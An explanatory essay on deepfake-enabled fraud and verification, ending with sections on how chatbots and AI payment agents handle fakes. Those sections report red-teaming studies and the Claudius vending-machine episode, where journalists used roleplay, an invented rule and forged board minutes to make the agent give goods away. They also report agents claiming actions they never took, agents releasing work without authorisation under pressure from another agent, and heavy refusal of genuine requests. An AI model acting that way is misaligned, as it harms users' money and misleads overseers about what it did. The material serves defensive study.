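The WhatsApp messages, phone calls and emails were all consistent with each other, but the criminals had started every one of those conversations. If Molesini had rung either man on a number he already had, the fraud would probably have ended there.

The same call would have stopped the Arup fraud at the first message, since the employee eventually discovered it by contacting head office. Secrecy need not have prevented the call, because asking the finance chief about his own confidential deal does not reveal it to anyone new.

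A finance chief who really ordered a payment has no reason to deny it, so if he says he didn't order it, the request is almost certainly fake. Eiswert's denial at Pikesville was almost useless as a check, because a guilty principal would probably have denied it too.

At five minutes a call, ringing back to check all 1,000 requests would take about 83 hours a year, or roughly two working weeks. Checking only the requests that name a new account would take much less time. The 22 such requests in the earlier example would take less than two hours, and an office with 60 would need five. If a clerk's time costs $50 an hour, five hours would cost $250, a small price for stopping a forged invoice for $50,000.

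The list of new accounts has to include existing suppliers who send new bank details, since fraudsters often redirect payments this way. The calls also become tedious. If 58 of the 60 confirm a genuine request, a busy clerk will be tempted to skip the next one, especially when the request sounds normal. If the firm lets the clerk decide whether to call, it is back to judging requests by plausibility. The rule works best if the payment system will not release the money until someone has recorded the call.

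### A second signature and a day's wait

In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of AI-generated images and the controls against them, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend that firms confirm new payment instructions on a verified number and send exceptions to a second approver. The second approver helps only if she brings some evidence of her own. Suppose each of two approvers would spot 40% of forgeries. If they judge independently, 36% of forgeries get past both. If the second simply trusts the first, 60% get through, the same as with one approver.

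Fideuram seems closer to the second case, because the finance director who started the transfers presumably had little to rely on except the chairman's word.

At Arup, a second approver who had not joined the video meeting might well have objected, unless she was one of the other Hong Kong staff whom the criminals had fooled. The criminals split the money into 15 transfers, so a weekly limit on the total sent to new accounts would have been harder to evade than a limit on single payments. A second listener adds very little when checking a clip like the Pikesville recording unless she knows the speaker or the source.

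A compulsory delay protects people from steps they can't undo. Bank transfers are partly reversible for a short time. Il Post explains that the receiving bank may be able to block the money if it learns of the fraud before the money leaves the account. A bank in China returned €40 million to Fideuram immediately, and a Portuguese bank later returned more. According to Reuters, about €36 million is still missing after passing through a network of accounts and into cryptocurrency.

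Holding the money for a day before it leaves gives the victim the same chance without relying on a foreign bank. Forgers insist on hurry partly because they know this. A fixed rule also spares a junior employee from arguing with someone who claims to be the boss, but it will sometimes make a genuine urgent payment late.

A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the message. The Arup employee had several nights to think during the week of payments, but the story was just as convincing on the second day as on the first.

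Waiting would have helped more at Pikesville, where other people were already looking for evidence. Within a week of the clip's appearance, the union had denied it was real and Farid had said AI had probably generated it. Anyone who waited until then would have had good reason not to post it.

### The book that Vigna recommended

One Tuesday in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, reports that they came from an unfamiliar number. The messages mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked for discretion. A caller posing as Vigna then phoned the executive.

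The caller had a convincing southern Italian accent and, unlike the fake participants in the Arup meeting, could hold a live conversation. He said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. He also said the deal might run into problems connected with China and required a currency transaction. The executive became suspicious and began to notice slight mechanical notes in the voice. When he said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

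The story comes from unnamed people familiar with it, and Ferrari declined to comment. It lends some support to judging messages by plausibility, because the strange request seems to have prompted the executive's doubt. But the Arup employee also had doubts, and settled them by looking at faces the criminals had supplied, while the Ferrari executive relied on information the criminals did not have.

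Asking for the book's title was a good test because almost any real boss would know the answer and almost no impostor would. If the real Vigna would remember the title 95 times in 100 and an impostor would guess it once in 10,000, a right answer is 9,500 times as likely to come from Vigna as from an impostor. A wrong answer is about 20 times as likely to come from an impostor, which justifies ringing back but not an accusation, since people do forget books.

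Private knowledge can leak. A criminal who has read someone's email may know about last week's recommendation, and an insider may have been in the room. At Pikesville, the forger had a recording of a private conversation with Eiswert, the principal, so he could have impersonated Eiswert on the phone and answered a question about what they had discussed that day.

A code word agreed in person is harder to find out, as long as nobody writes it in an email. Farid and his wife have one for emergencies such as a kidnapping, and after the cloned-voice attack he and the lawyer chose one for the rest of the case. Hong Kong's police also recommend a code word, according to Chin's *What you see or hear may not be real!* (2025). Other tips on their list, such as asking a caller to make particular gestures or switching to another language, depend on flaws in the technology and will stop working as it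 improves.

Any question might have exposed the recordings at Arup, but a junior employee was unlikely to ask one. The Ferrari executive, by contrast, called his chief executive by his first name and felt able to challenge him. A firm can make such challenges easier by having senior people invite them, so that a clerk who asks for the code word is following their orders. This check would not have worked on the Pikesville recording, because there was no live speaker to question.

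### Records of where a file came from

A provenance record is meant to show where a file came from without anyone judging its contents. Under the industry standard C2PA, software adds signed statements to a file that describe who or what created it and how it was edited. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself that a matching detector can recover. Google and OpenAI watermark the output of their image generators.

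A recovered watermark is strong evidence that AI made or edited a file, and Wu and colleagues describe how Google's detector helped expose a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. But a record of a file's origin covers only the file, so a genuine photograph can still circulate with a false caption. A fake can also do harm despite its label. Chinese authorities detained a man who had published a false video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post was labelled as AI-made.

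A missing record proves very little. Converting a file, taking a screenshot or sending a clip through some apps can remove the signed statements, and researchers have shown that software can strip watermarks. Suppose that one genuine recording in ten reaches its audience with an intact camera record and that no fake does. A fake is then only about 1.1 times as likely as a genuine recording to lack a record. A listener who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a clip is fake should move to about 1 to 8 on finding no record.

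The lack of an AI watermark is no more reassuring. If 30% of all fakes still carry a mark when they reach an audience, finding none reduces the odds of a fake by less than a third. But a careful forger will choose a tool that leaves no mark, such as an open model running on his own computer, so a missing mark barely changes the odds that a message is a careful fake.

New rules will probably make marks more common without changing this. Transparency duties under the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. As viewers get used to seeing marks, they may treat an unmarked fake as genuine.

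Provenance records would not have shown whether the Pikesville clip was real. A stranger sent it by email, and a real secret phone recording would probably have had no provenance record either. At Arup, the employee was watching a call and had no file to inspect. A payment order in the company's own system, approved from the finance chief's own account, would have been the useful record there. Wu and colleagues advise that an emailed document or screenshot may start a request, but that final approval must be based on records of that kind.

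### Software that listens for fakes

Forensic detectors look for traces that generators leave, such as the unnatural silences in the Pikesville clip. Their results are often much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had circulated in 2024. On a standard measure, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so these figures are more useful as a warning about laboratory scores than as a guide to current products.

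Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. If a detector catches 90% of fake calls and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones, then in 1,000 calls with two fakes it will flag about 20 genuine calls and probably both fakes. A flagged call has about an 8% chance of being fake, which is ample reason to ring back. Farid, whose company sells such software for video meetings, thinks keeping the false alarm rate low is the hardest part, because people ignore a tool that is often wrong, as they ignore car alarms.

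Farid expects detectors to work on live calls before they work on files, because a criminal on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while someone making a file can work on it all day. The Arup criminals seem to have prepared recordings in advance and played them on a call. A detector might have flagged the meeting, but a forger who knows that a firm uses one can first test the footage against similar software.

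At Pikesville, detectors gave the right answer, but the public didn't learn of it until March, two months after the clip spread. If the five methods all look for the same flaws, their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among five independent witnesses would be.

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, warn courts against any remedy that assumes a fake will always contain some sign that it is fake, because they expect fakes that nobody can distinguish from genuine recordings. They argue that courts can cope because they have always had to deal with lying witnesses, paintings and doctored photographs. Lawyers on each side can question where a recording came from, who had a motive to make it and what other evidence supports it. Detectives cleared Eiswert largely in this way, but it took them more than three months, which is workable for a court but too long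 for people judging a post on social media.

### Nobody to ring

A person who sees a viral clip lacks most of these protections. A clerk can hold a payment, look up the finance chief in a directory and ask whether he sent the message. A stranger who heard the Pikesville recording on Instagram did not know who had supplied it and had no number to call.

People are easier to fool with a fake on social media than in an accounts office. Cavedon-Taylor points out that a fake on social media only has to fool people who glance at it on a small phone screen and hurry to share it, and that corrections don't spread as widely as the original.

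The usual advice is to search for more information, but this can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments that searching online to check false news articles made people more likely to believe them. This happened mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. When few reliable outlets have covered a claim, a search mostly finds other sources repeating it.

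Anyone who searched for Eiswert's name on 17 January would probably have found copies of the clip and a school district calling the remarks offensive. These would have looked like separate sources, but they all led back to one email. Searching works better for a claim about a president or a war, because reporters will already have checked it.

### Holding off

Someone who can't check a clip can suspend judgement, making no claim about Eiswert and not passing the recording on. If they instead call every recording they can't check fake, they will be wrong whenever one is genuine, and they will add to the liar's dividend.

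Most viewers lose almost nothing by waiting to judge a clip, because none of their decisions depend on whether it is genuine. Suppose a viewer thinks that incriminating clips like this one are genuine nine times in ten. If he is right and shares ten of them, he will on average help to ruin one innocent person. If he waited a few weeks, he could still share the nine genuine recordings, with better evidence.

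Genuine secret recordings are the strongest argument against waiting. Ambra Battilana Gutierrez's recording of Harvey Weinstein and the Australian mother's recording of a teacher documented real abuse, and an institution may bury a complaint if nobody makes it public. People who have experienced racism that those in authority would not acknowledge have good reason to distrust requests for patience.

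People can still send a recording to someone able to investigate it. It was reasonable for the Pikesville teacher to forward the email to the press and the NAACP, since either could have asked who sent it and why. But the teacher also sent it to a pupil, which meant it could spread without anyone checking it first.

The school district could not just wait, because a principal who had really said those things should not have been running a school. It could send Eiswert home while it investigated, but it did not have to condemn the remarks before it knew whether anyone had made them. That caution would also have helped a guilty principal. The district could have limited that benefit by announcing which checks it was making and when it would publish the results.

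## What can AI assistants do against believable fakes?

A parent who received the Pikesville clip today could upload it to a chatbot and ask whether it was real, but chatbots have done badly at answering that question. They are better at reading the watermark in a file, and they could probably help most by interrupting people who are about to send money or spread an accusation. Some assistants can make payments themselves, which gives criminals a reason to deceive them too.

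### Asking a chatbot whether it happened

A language model learns by predicting text, which gives it a good sense of which events are ordinary and which are strange. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reported that models' internal representations reflect how plausible people find an event. If someone asks a model whether something happened and it doesn't search for evidence, it can only compare the claim with what it learned in training. That is a plausibility check like a person's, except that the model's knowledge stops at a fixed date.

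On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question well, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines might have caused the confusion.

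Goldberg's argument that one would have heard about such an event by now does not work for a model that isn't searching. The ChatGPT version that Wired used had training data ending in September 2024, which would have contained no report of the capture whether or not it happened, so the lack of reports was not evidence either way.

ChatGPT could have searched the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that it searched and answered correctly when the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, asked it the same question on 5 January. Searching is slow and expensive, so an automatic system decides when a question needs it, and the Tow Center blamed that system. A Perplexity spokesman said his company's system had flagged Wired's question as "likely fraud" and devoted less computing power to it. If the system flagged the question for its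 strangeness, it checked the claim less because the claim sounded suspicious.

Chatbots make the opposite mistake with fakes that sound ordinary. *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its analysts made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's video generator Sora, removed the visible watermarks with a free tool, and asked three chatbots whether each video was real and whether AI had generated it. Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 38 of 40 answers, ChatGPT in 37 and Gemini in 31. The Decoder presumes the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

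One video seemed to show an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted it as real and pointed to news sources that supposedly confirmed the incident or were consistent with it. Similarly, many listeners took similar events elsewhere as evidence that the Pikesville clip was real.

NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, although "I can't tell" would have been an honest reply. Its test also included no genuine videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have got a perfect score. Still, the chatbots rarely said that they could not detect AI content. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. An OpenAI spokesman conceded to NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

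This means a video is only slightly more likely to be real if a chatbot doesn't flag it as fake. Suppose someone thinks a video is as likely to be fake as real, and ChatGPT doesn't flag it. Even if ChatGPT never called a genuine video fake, the chance that this one is fake would fall only from 50% to 48%.

Inspecting an image more closely helps less as image generators improve. *Beyond Generation* (2026) tested how well six models could judge AI-generated faces from a single image. Gemini 2.5 recognised 80% of the faces made by Google's image generator of the same generation, but only 40% of those made by its successor, Gemini 3. On average, the six models recognised about half of the Gemini 3 faces.

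### What a search can find

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini on the claims it was investigating, just before it published each article. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Several models accepted a fake photograph of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight, and several accepted a fake picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission. Both pictures illustrated real events. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake when it labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

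Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so its 39 errors don't give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the testers had used a developer channel and supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. But by then, many of Full Fact's articles were online for Gemini to find.

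The articles seem to have helped. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture changed its answer after Full Fact published its check, though some other errors remained. A chatbot that searches the web is therefore a convenient way to find a fact-check, if someone has written one. But nobody publishes fact-checks of invoices, and none existed for the Pikesville clip on the evening it spread.

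*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much web search helps when no article gives the answer. The study selected 222 doctored videos that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not recognise as false by looking. Nine models then searched for related footage and had to explain what was wrong with each video. The best, GPT-5.5, found 61% of the false points and fully explained 43% of the videos.

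GPT-5.5's success depended heavily on how the video had been faked. When editors had spliced in footage from other events to make a real event look better or worse, it found 99% of the false points. It found only 17% when someone had inserted an AI-generated scene and 11% when they had swapped a face. One likely reason is that spliced footage has an original somewhere on the web, while a generated scene has none. The models also tended to mistake AI-generated material for ordinary editing and to stop searching too early.

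The fake meeting at Arup had no original to find, and only the colleagues it imitated could have exposed it. Newer models will probably search better, but better search would not have helped there.

### Reading the marks in a file

After Maduro's capture, an AI assistant helped identify a widely shared image of his arrival in custody as fake. PolitiFact had Gemini examine an uncropped copy, and Gemini found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's tools add to the images they make. The capture itself was real, so anyone who judged the picture by its content would have had good reason to believe it.

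Gemini can now check images, video and audio for SynthID and look for signed records of a file's origin, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. OpenAI has a public page that checks images, audio and PDFs for signs that they came from its own tools.

Each company's checks mainly detect content made with its own tools. In NewsGuard's test, Gemini identified all five images made by Google's generator, even after the testers removed the visible mark, but it usually missed videos from OpenAI's Sora. If a criminal clones a voice with another firm's software, the clone will pass both companies' checks.

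OpenAI warns users that a match doesn't show whether an image is accurate or in its proper context. An assistant should be just as clear that finding no mark barely changes the odds that an image is AI-generated. Google's example reply, "No SynthID detected in the visuals", is accurate but leaves the user to work out what it means.

Google also says that Gemini adds its own reasoning to the result of the scan. The user then gets a dependable test and a much less dependable opinion in one reply. When the test finds nothing, the opinion is all that remains, and it may well be that the video looks real. A more useful reply to someone who uploads a recording like the Pikesville clip would be:

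> I found no watermark from Google's tools and no record of where this file came from. Most genuine phone recordings lack both, as do fakes made with many other companies' tools, so this doesn't tell you whether the recording is real. Do you know who made it, and can you ask them?

### Warnings about the message or about the next step

An assistant on a phone or in a company's payment system could also warn users without being asked. Its designers could have it respond to odd content, such as a strange sender address or an unlikely promise. Or they could have it ignore how the message sounds and step in when the user is about to do something expensive or hard to undo, such as paying an account for the first time, making an irreversible transfer, sending a payment that someone has asked them to keep secret, or posting an accusation against a named person.

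Wu and colleagues favour basing the strictness of a check on the decision that depends on it. They point out that even a visibly flawed image can cause an expensive mistake if the recipient defers to whoever seems to have sent it.

An invented example shows why it matters what triggers a warning. Suppose a woman receives 10,000 messages and calls a year, including six clumsy fakes and four careful ones. She would act on one of the clumsy fakes and two of the careful ones. A warning system triggered by odd content flags 80% of the clumsy fakes and 2% of everything else. A system triggered by consequences warns her before every risky step, and she takes 50 such steps a year for genuine reasons.

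| | Odd content | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in a year | 205 | 53 |
| Warnings about fakes she would have ignored | 4 | 0 |
| Warnings about fakes she would have acted on | 0.8 | 3 |

Most of the warnings about odd content that look useful concern fakes she had already spotted. The warnings based on consequences come about once a week and cover all three fakes that could hurt her, because they don't depend on the forger making a mistake.

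This assumes she pays equal attention to both kinds of warning, which she may not. "The sender's address is misspelled" gives her a reason to stop, but she may get used to clicking past "Are you sure you know this payee?" The odd-content warnings would prevent as much harm if she heeded them about three and a half times as often as the other kind. A bank could measure this by randomly giving customers one warning or the other and comparing how many stopped to check and how much they lost. The hospital study is a reason for caution, because training there made no difference to how many people clicked on the believable notice about vacation.

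An assistant that decides when to check a claim by the consequences of acting on it also needs less private information. Looking for odd content requires reading every message and listening to every call, whereas a banking app already has a record of whether a payee is new. Secrecy is the exception, because the request for it is in the message, but the app could ask the customer whether anyone has told her to keep the payment quiet.

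Neither trigger suits every fake. Satta, the philosopher who believed two false images of American politicians, just scrolled on, so a consequence trigger would never have fired. Odd-content warnings still have some use against clumsy fakes like those in the example, and a system could use both triggers if it limited interruptions.

### What to tell the clerk and the parent

At Arup, a consequence warning would have appeared when the employee entered the first transfer. The fake video meeting had already removed the employee's doubts, so it would have been useless to ask whether the request seemed suspicious. The warning would have needed to tell the employee what to do:

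> The company has never paid this account before. Before you send the money, I suggest ringing the chief financial officer on the number in the staff directory, not one from the message or the meeting. I can't tell whether the request is genuine, and the meeting doesn't settle it, because software can copy faces and voices. A genuine deal can wait while you ring him, and you can ask him about it even if it's confidential, because he already knows.

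The reply doesn't accuse anybody, so the employee could follow it without deciding that the boss was a fraud. It also addresses the secrecy, the best excuse for not calling. The criminals spread 15 transfers over five accounts, so the warning would have appeared at least five times.

A Pikesville parent had less to check and nobody to ring. On the evening of 17 January 2024, a good answer to "Is this real?" might have been:

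> I can't tell whether this is Mr Eiswert. A cloned voice would sound like him too, so comparing the clip with other recordings won't settle it. I can find many copies of the clip, but nobody has said who recorded it. His union says AI generated it, and the school district says it is investigating. You can ask the district what it is checking and when it will report. If you share the clip and it turns out to be fake, you can't undo the sharing.

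This reply doesn't call the recording fake, because hardly anyone outside the school had good evidence of that yet, and because telling parents it was fake would have been terrible if Eiswert had said those words. Some parents would still have ignored the reply. Others might have thought the assistant was protecting the principal, as readers thought of the union when it denied that the clip was real.

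### When the assistant can pay

Visa and Mastercard have both introduced services meant to let AI agents pay on behalf of their users. He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, tested how easily impostors could mislead such agents. They simulated more than 30 apps, including payment, shopping and messaging apps, and wrote 320 attacks in Chinese and English with help from fraud specialists. In each attack, a second AI posed as someone the user might trust and tried to talk the agent into sending money or giving away private information. The table shows results for some models on the Chinese tasks.

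| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Suspicious claims the agent checked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 9.9% |

The ranking depends on language. On the English tasks, attacks succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 39% against Gemini 3.1. GPT-6 was not tested on these tasks.

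Believable attacks succeeded much more often than clumsy ones. At most 31% of attacks written by language models succeeded against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84% of those written by people. The machine-written attacks asked for unrealistic sums without building up to them and mentioned made-up facts about the user. The human-written ones might start with $50 for parking and reach a $3,000 deposit for surgery several messages later. The comparison suggests that agents, too, fall for requests that sound right, though it used one small model and the two sets also differed in other ways, such as emotional appeal.

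The agents rarely checked, even when they could have rung a relative who would have denied the story. Attacks succeeded much more often when no such check was available. In the hardest tasks, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the impostor's story, so the agent could go ahead with more confidence. The employees who rang the false lawyer in the alleged New York scheme were in the same position.

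Agents also claimed to have done things they had not. An agent might write that it had called the police when it had not. A company that requires a phone call before a new payment should therefore confirm the call in the phone system's records rather than rely on the agent's report.

Refusing more often is a poor solution. GPT-5.4 refused 45% of genuine requests from real contacts. With an added safety instruction, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded on the Chinese tasks, but it refused 55% of genuine requests. If we count every failed attack as a refusal, GPT-5.4 was about 1.8 times as likely to refuse a false request as a genuine one, with or without the instruction, so the instruction made it refuse more of both without making it better at telling them apart.

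Training a model to perform the checks worked better. He et al. rewarded Qwen3-8B for each useful step, such as verifying a claim, while it faced simulated impostors. The attack success rate fell from 84% to 39%, and the model refused only 5% of genuine requests. By the same calculation, a refusal was then about 12 times as likely for a false request as for a genuine one. But an agent that still fails this often should not control a bank account by itself.

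### Forged minutes in the newsroom

People have also deceived agents outside simulations. In late 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try to outwit "Claudius", a version of its Claude model that ran a vending machine. Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, carried by To Vima, describes three ways journalists got it to give things away.

One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. A colleague invented a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. The invented rule was far more plausible than the Soviet story and seems to have taken much less work, though the long conversations may have already made Claudius less reliable at following its instructions.

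Anthropic then added a newer model and a second agent, "Seymour Cash", to supervise Claudius as chief executive. The first reporter returned with a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve things and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on, Seymour eventually accepted it, and everything was free again. Only snacks were at stake in this case, but people use the same kind of document to authorise large payments.

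A similar trick worked in Anthropic's own offices. In *Project Vend* (2025), an employee claimed without evidence that a whole section of the company had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius accepted this, confused choosing a name with choosing a boss, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now in charge.

Like a trusting colleague, Seymour was a weak second approver because it shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Seymour granted customers' requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic got better results by making Claudius follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

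Those Claude models are now more than a year old, and Anthropic gave them fewer safeguards than its ordinary products. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the problem has shrunk in some newer models but not gone away.

### Keeping permission out of the message

A forged board minute worked because Claudius learned who was in charge from the same messages in which people asked it for favours. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions that such a message can blur: who sent it, whether its claims are true, and whether the user has permitted the action. At Fideuram, the finance staff knew that the order came from their chairman, who presumably had the authority to give it, but the story behind it was false.

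In Boots's experiments, an agent running on a small model, Qwen3-4B, prepared briefings with help from a second agent. The user had authorised only a draft, but the second agent pressed for its release. When the second agent also reminded the first that it had already agreed to help, requests for unauthorised release rose from 43% to 97%, though the first agent's facts remained correct.

Boots then compared several defences in a separate set of attacks. Showing the agent where each report came from raised violations from 48% to 76%. Giving it trusted checks of the evidence and of the user's actual permissions cut violations to 15%. A separate program compared every requested action with the permission record and blocked all the unauthorised ones that remained. The agent still completed all 80 of its legitimate test tasks under each defence. These results come from only one small model and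 two fictional office tasks, but this kind of block does not depend on how persuasive a message is, because the program never reads it.

Such a block can still let forged invoices through. An accounts agent allowed to pay suppliers up to $50,000 can pay a false bill for $40,000 without exceeding its authority. The permission therefore has to depend on facts the forger cannot supply, such as a record that someone called the supplier on its old number before the agent paid a new account. An agent that follows this rule might do better than a clerk, since it has no reason to feel embarrassed about questioning the boss or bored by the sixtieth call. The program must enforce the rule, though, because the agents in He and colleagues' test seldom checked when they had the choice.

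### Assistants that teach suspicion

An assistant that keeps pointing out tricks might make its users doubt honest messages, as some warnings do. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, looked for this effect in language models and American adults. They drew up a list of persuasion tactics from 214,646 fact-checked claims, explained the tactics to both groups, then asked them to rate the believability of new claims from 1 to 7.

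The explanation alone made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at judging claims it reported knowing nothing about. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. With an added reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims was 1.96 points, compared with 0.88 with no briefing.

Among the 749 people, the full briefing did not significantly improve discernment overall. It did help with unfamiliar claims, where the gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.42 points wider than without a briefing. Belief in true claims stayed at about 5.1 under every briefing, so an assistant can explain manipulation without making people cynical, at least in a single session.

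The same lesson would probably help less with a forged payment request. The tactics that clustered most tightly in Guo and colleagues' collection were conspiracy, fear and fabrication, and a careful invoice forger uses little of the first two. The forger does rely on the boss's authority, but real bosses do too, so an assistant that warned the clerk about every appeal to authority would also warn her about most of the legitimate requests she handles.
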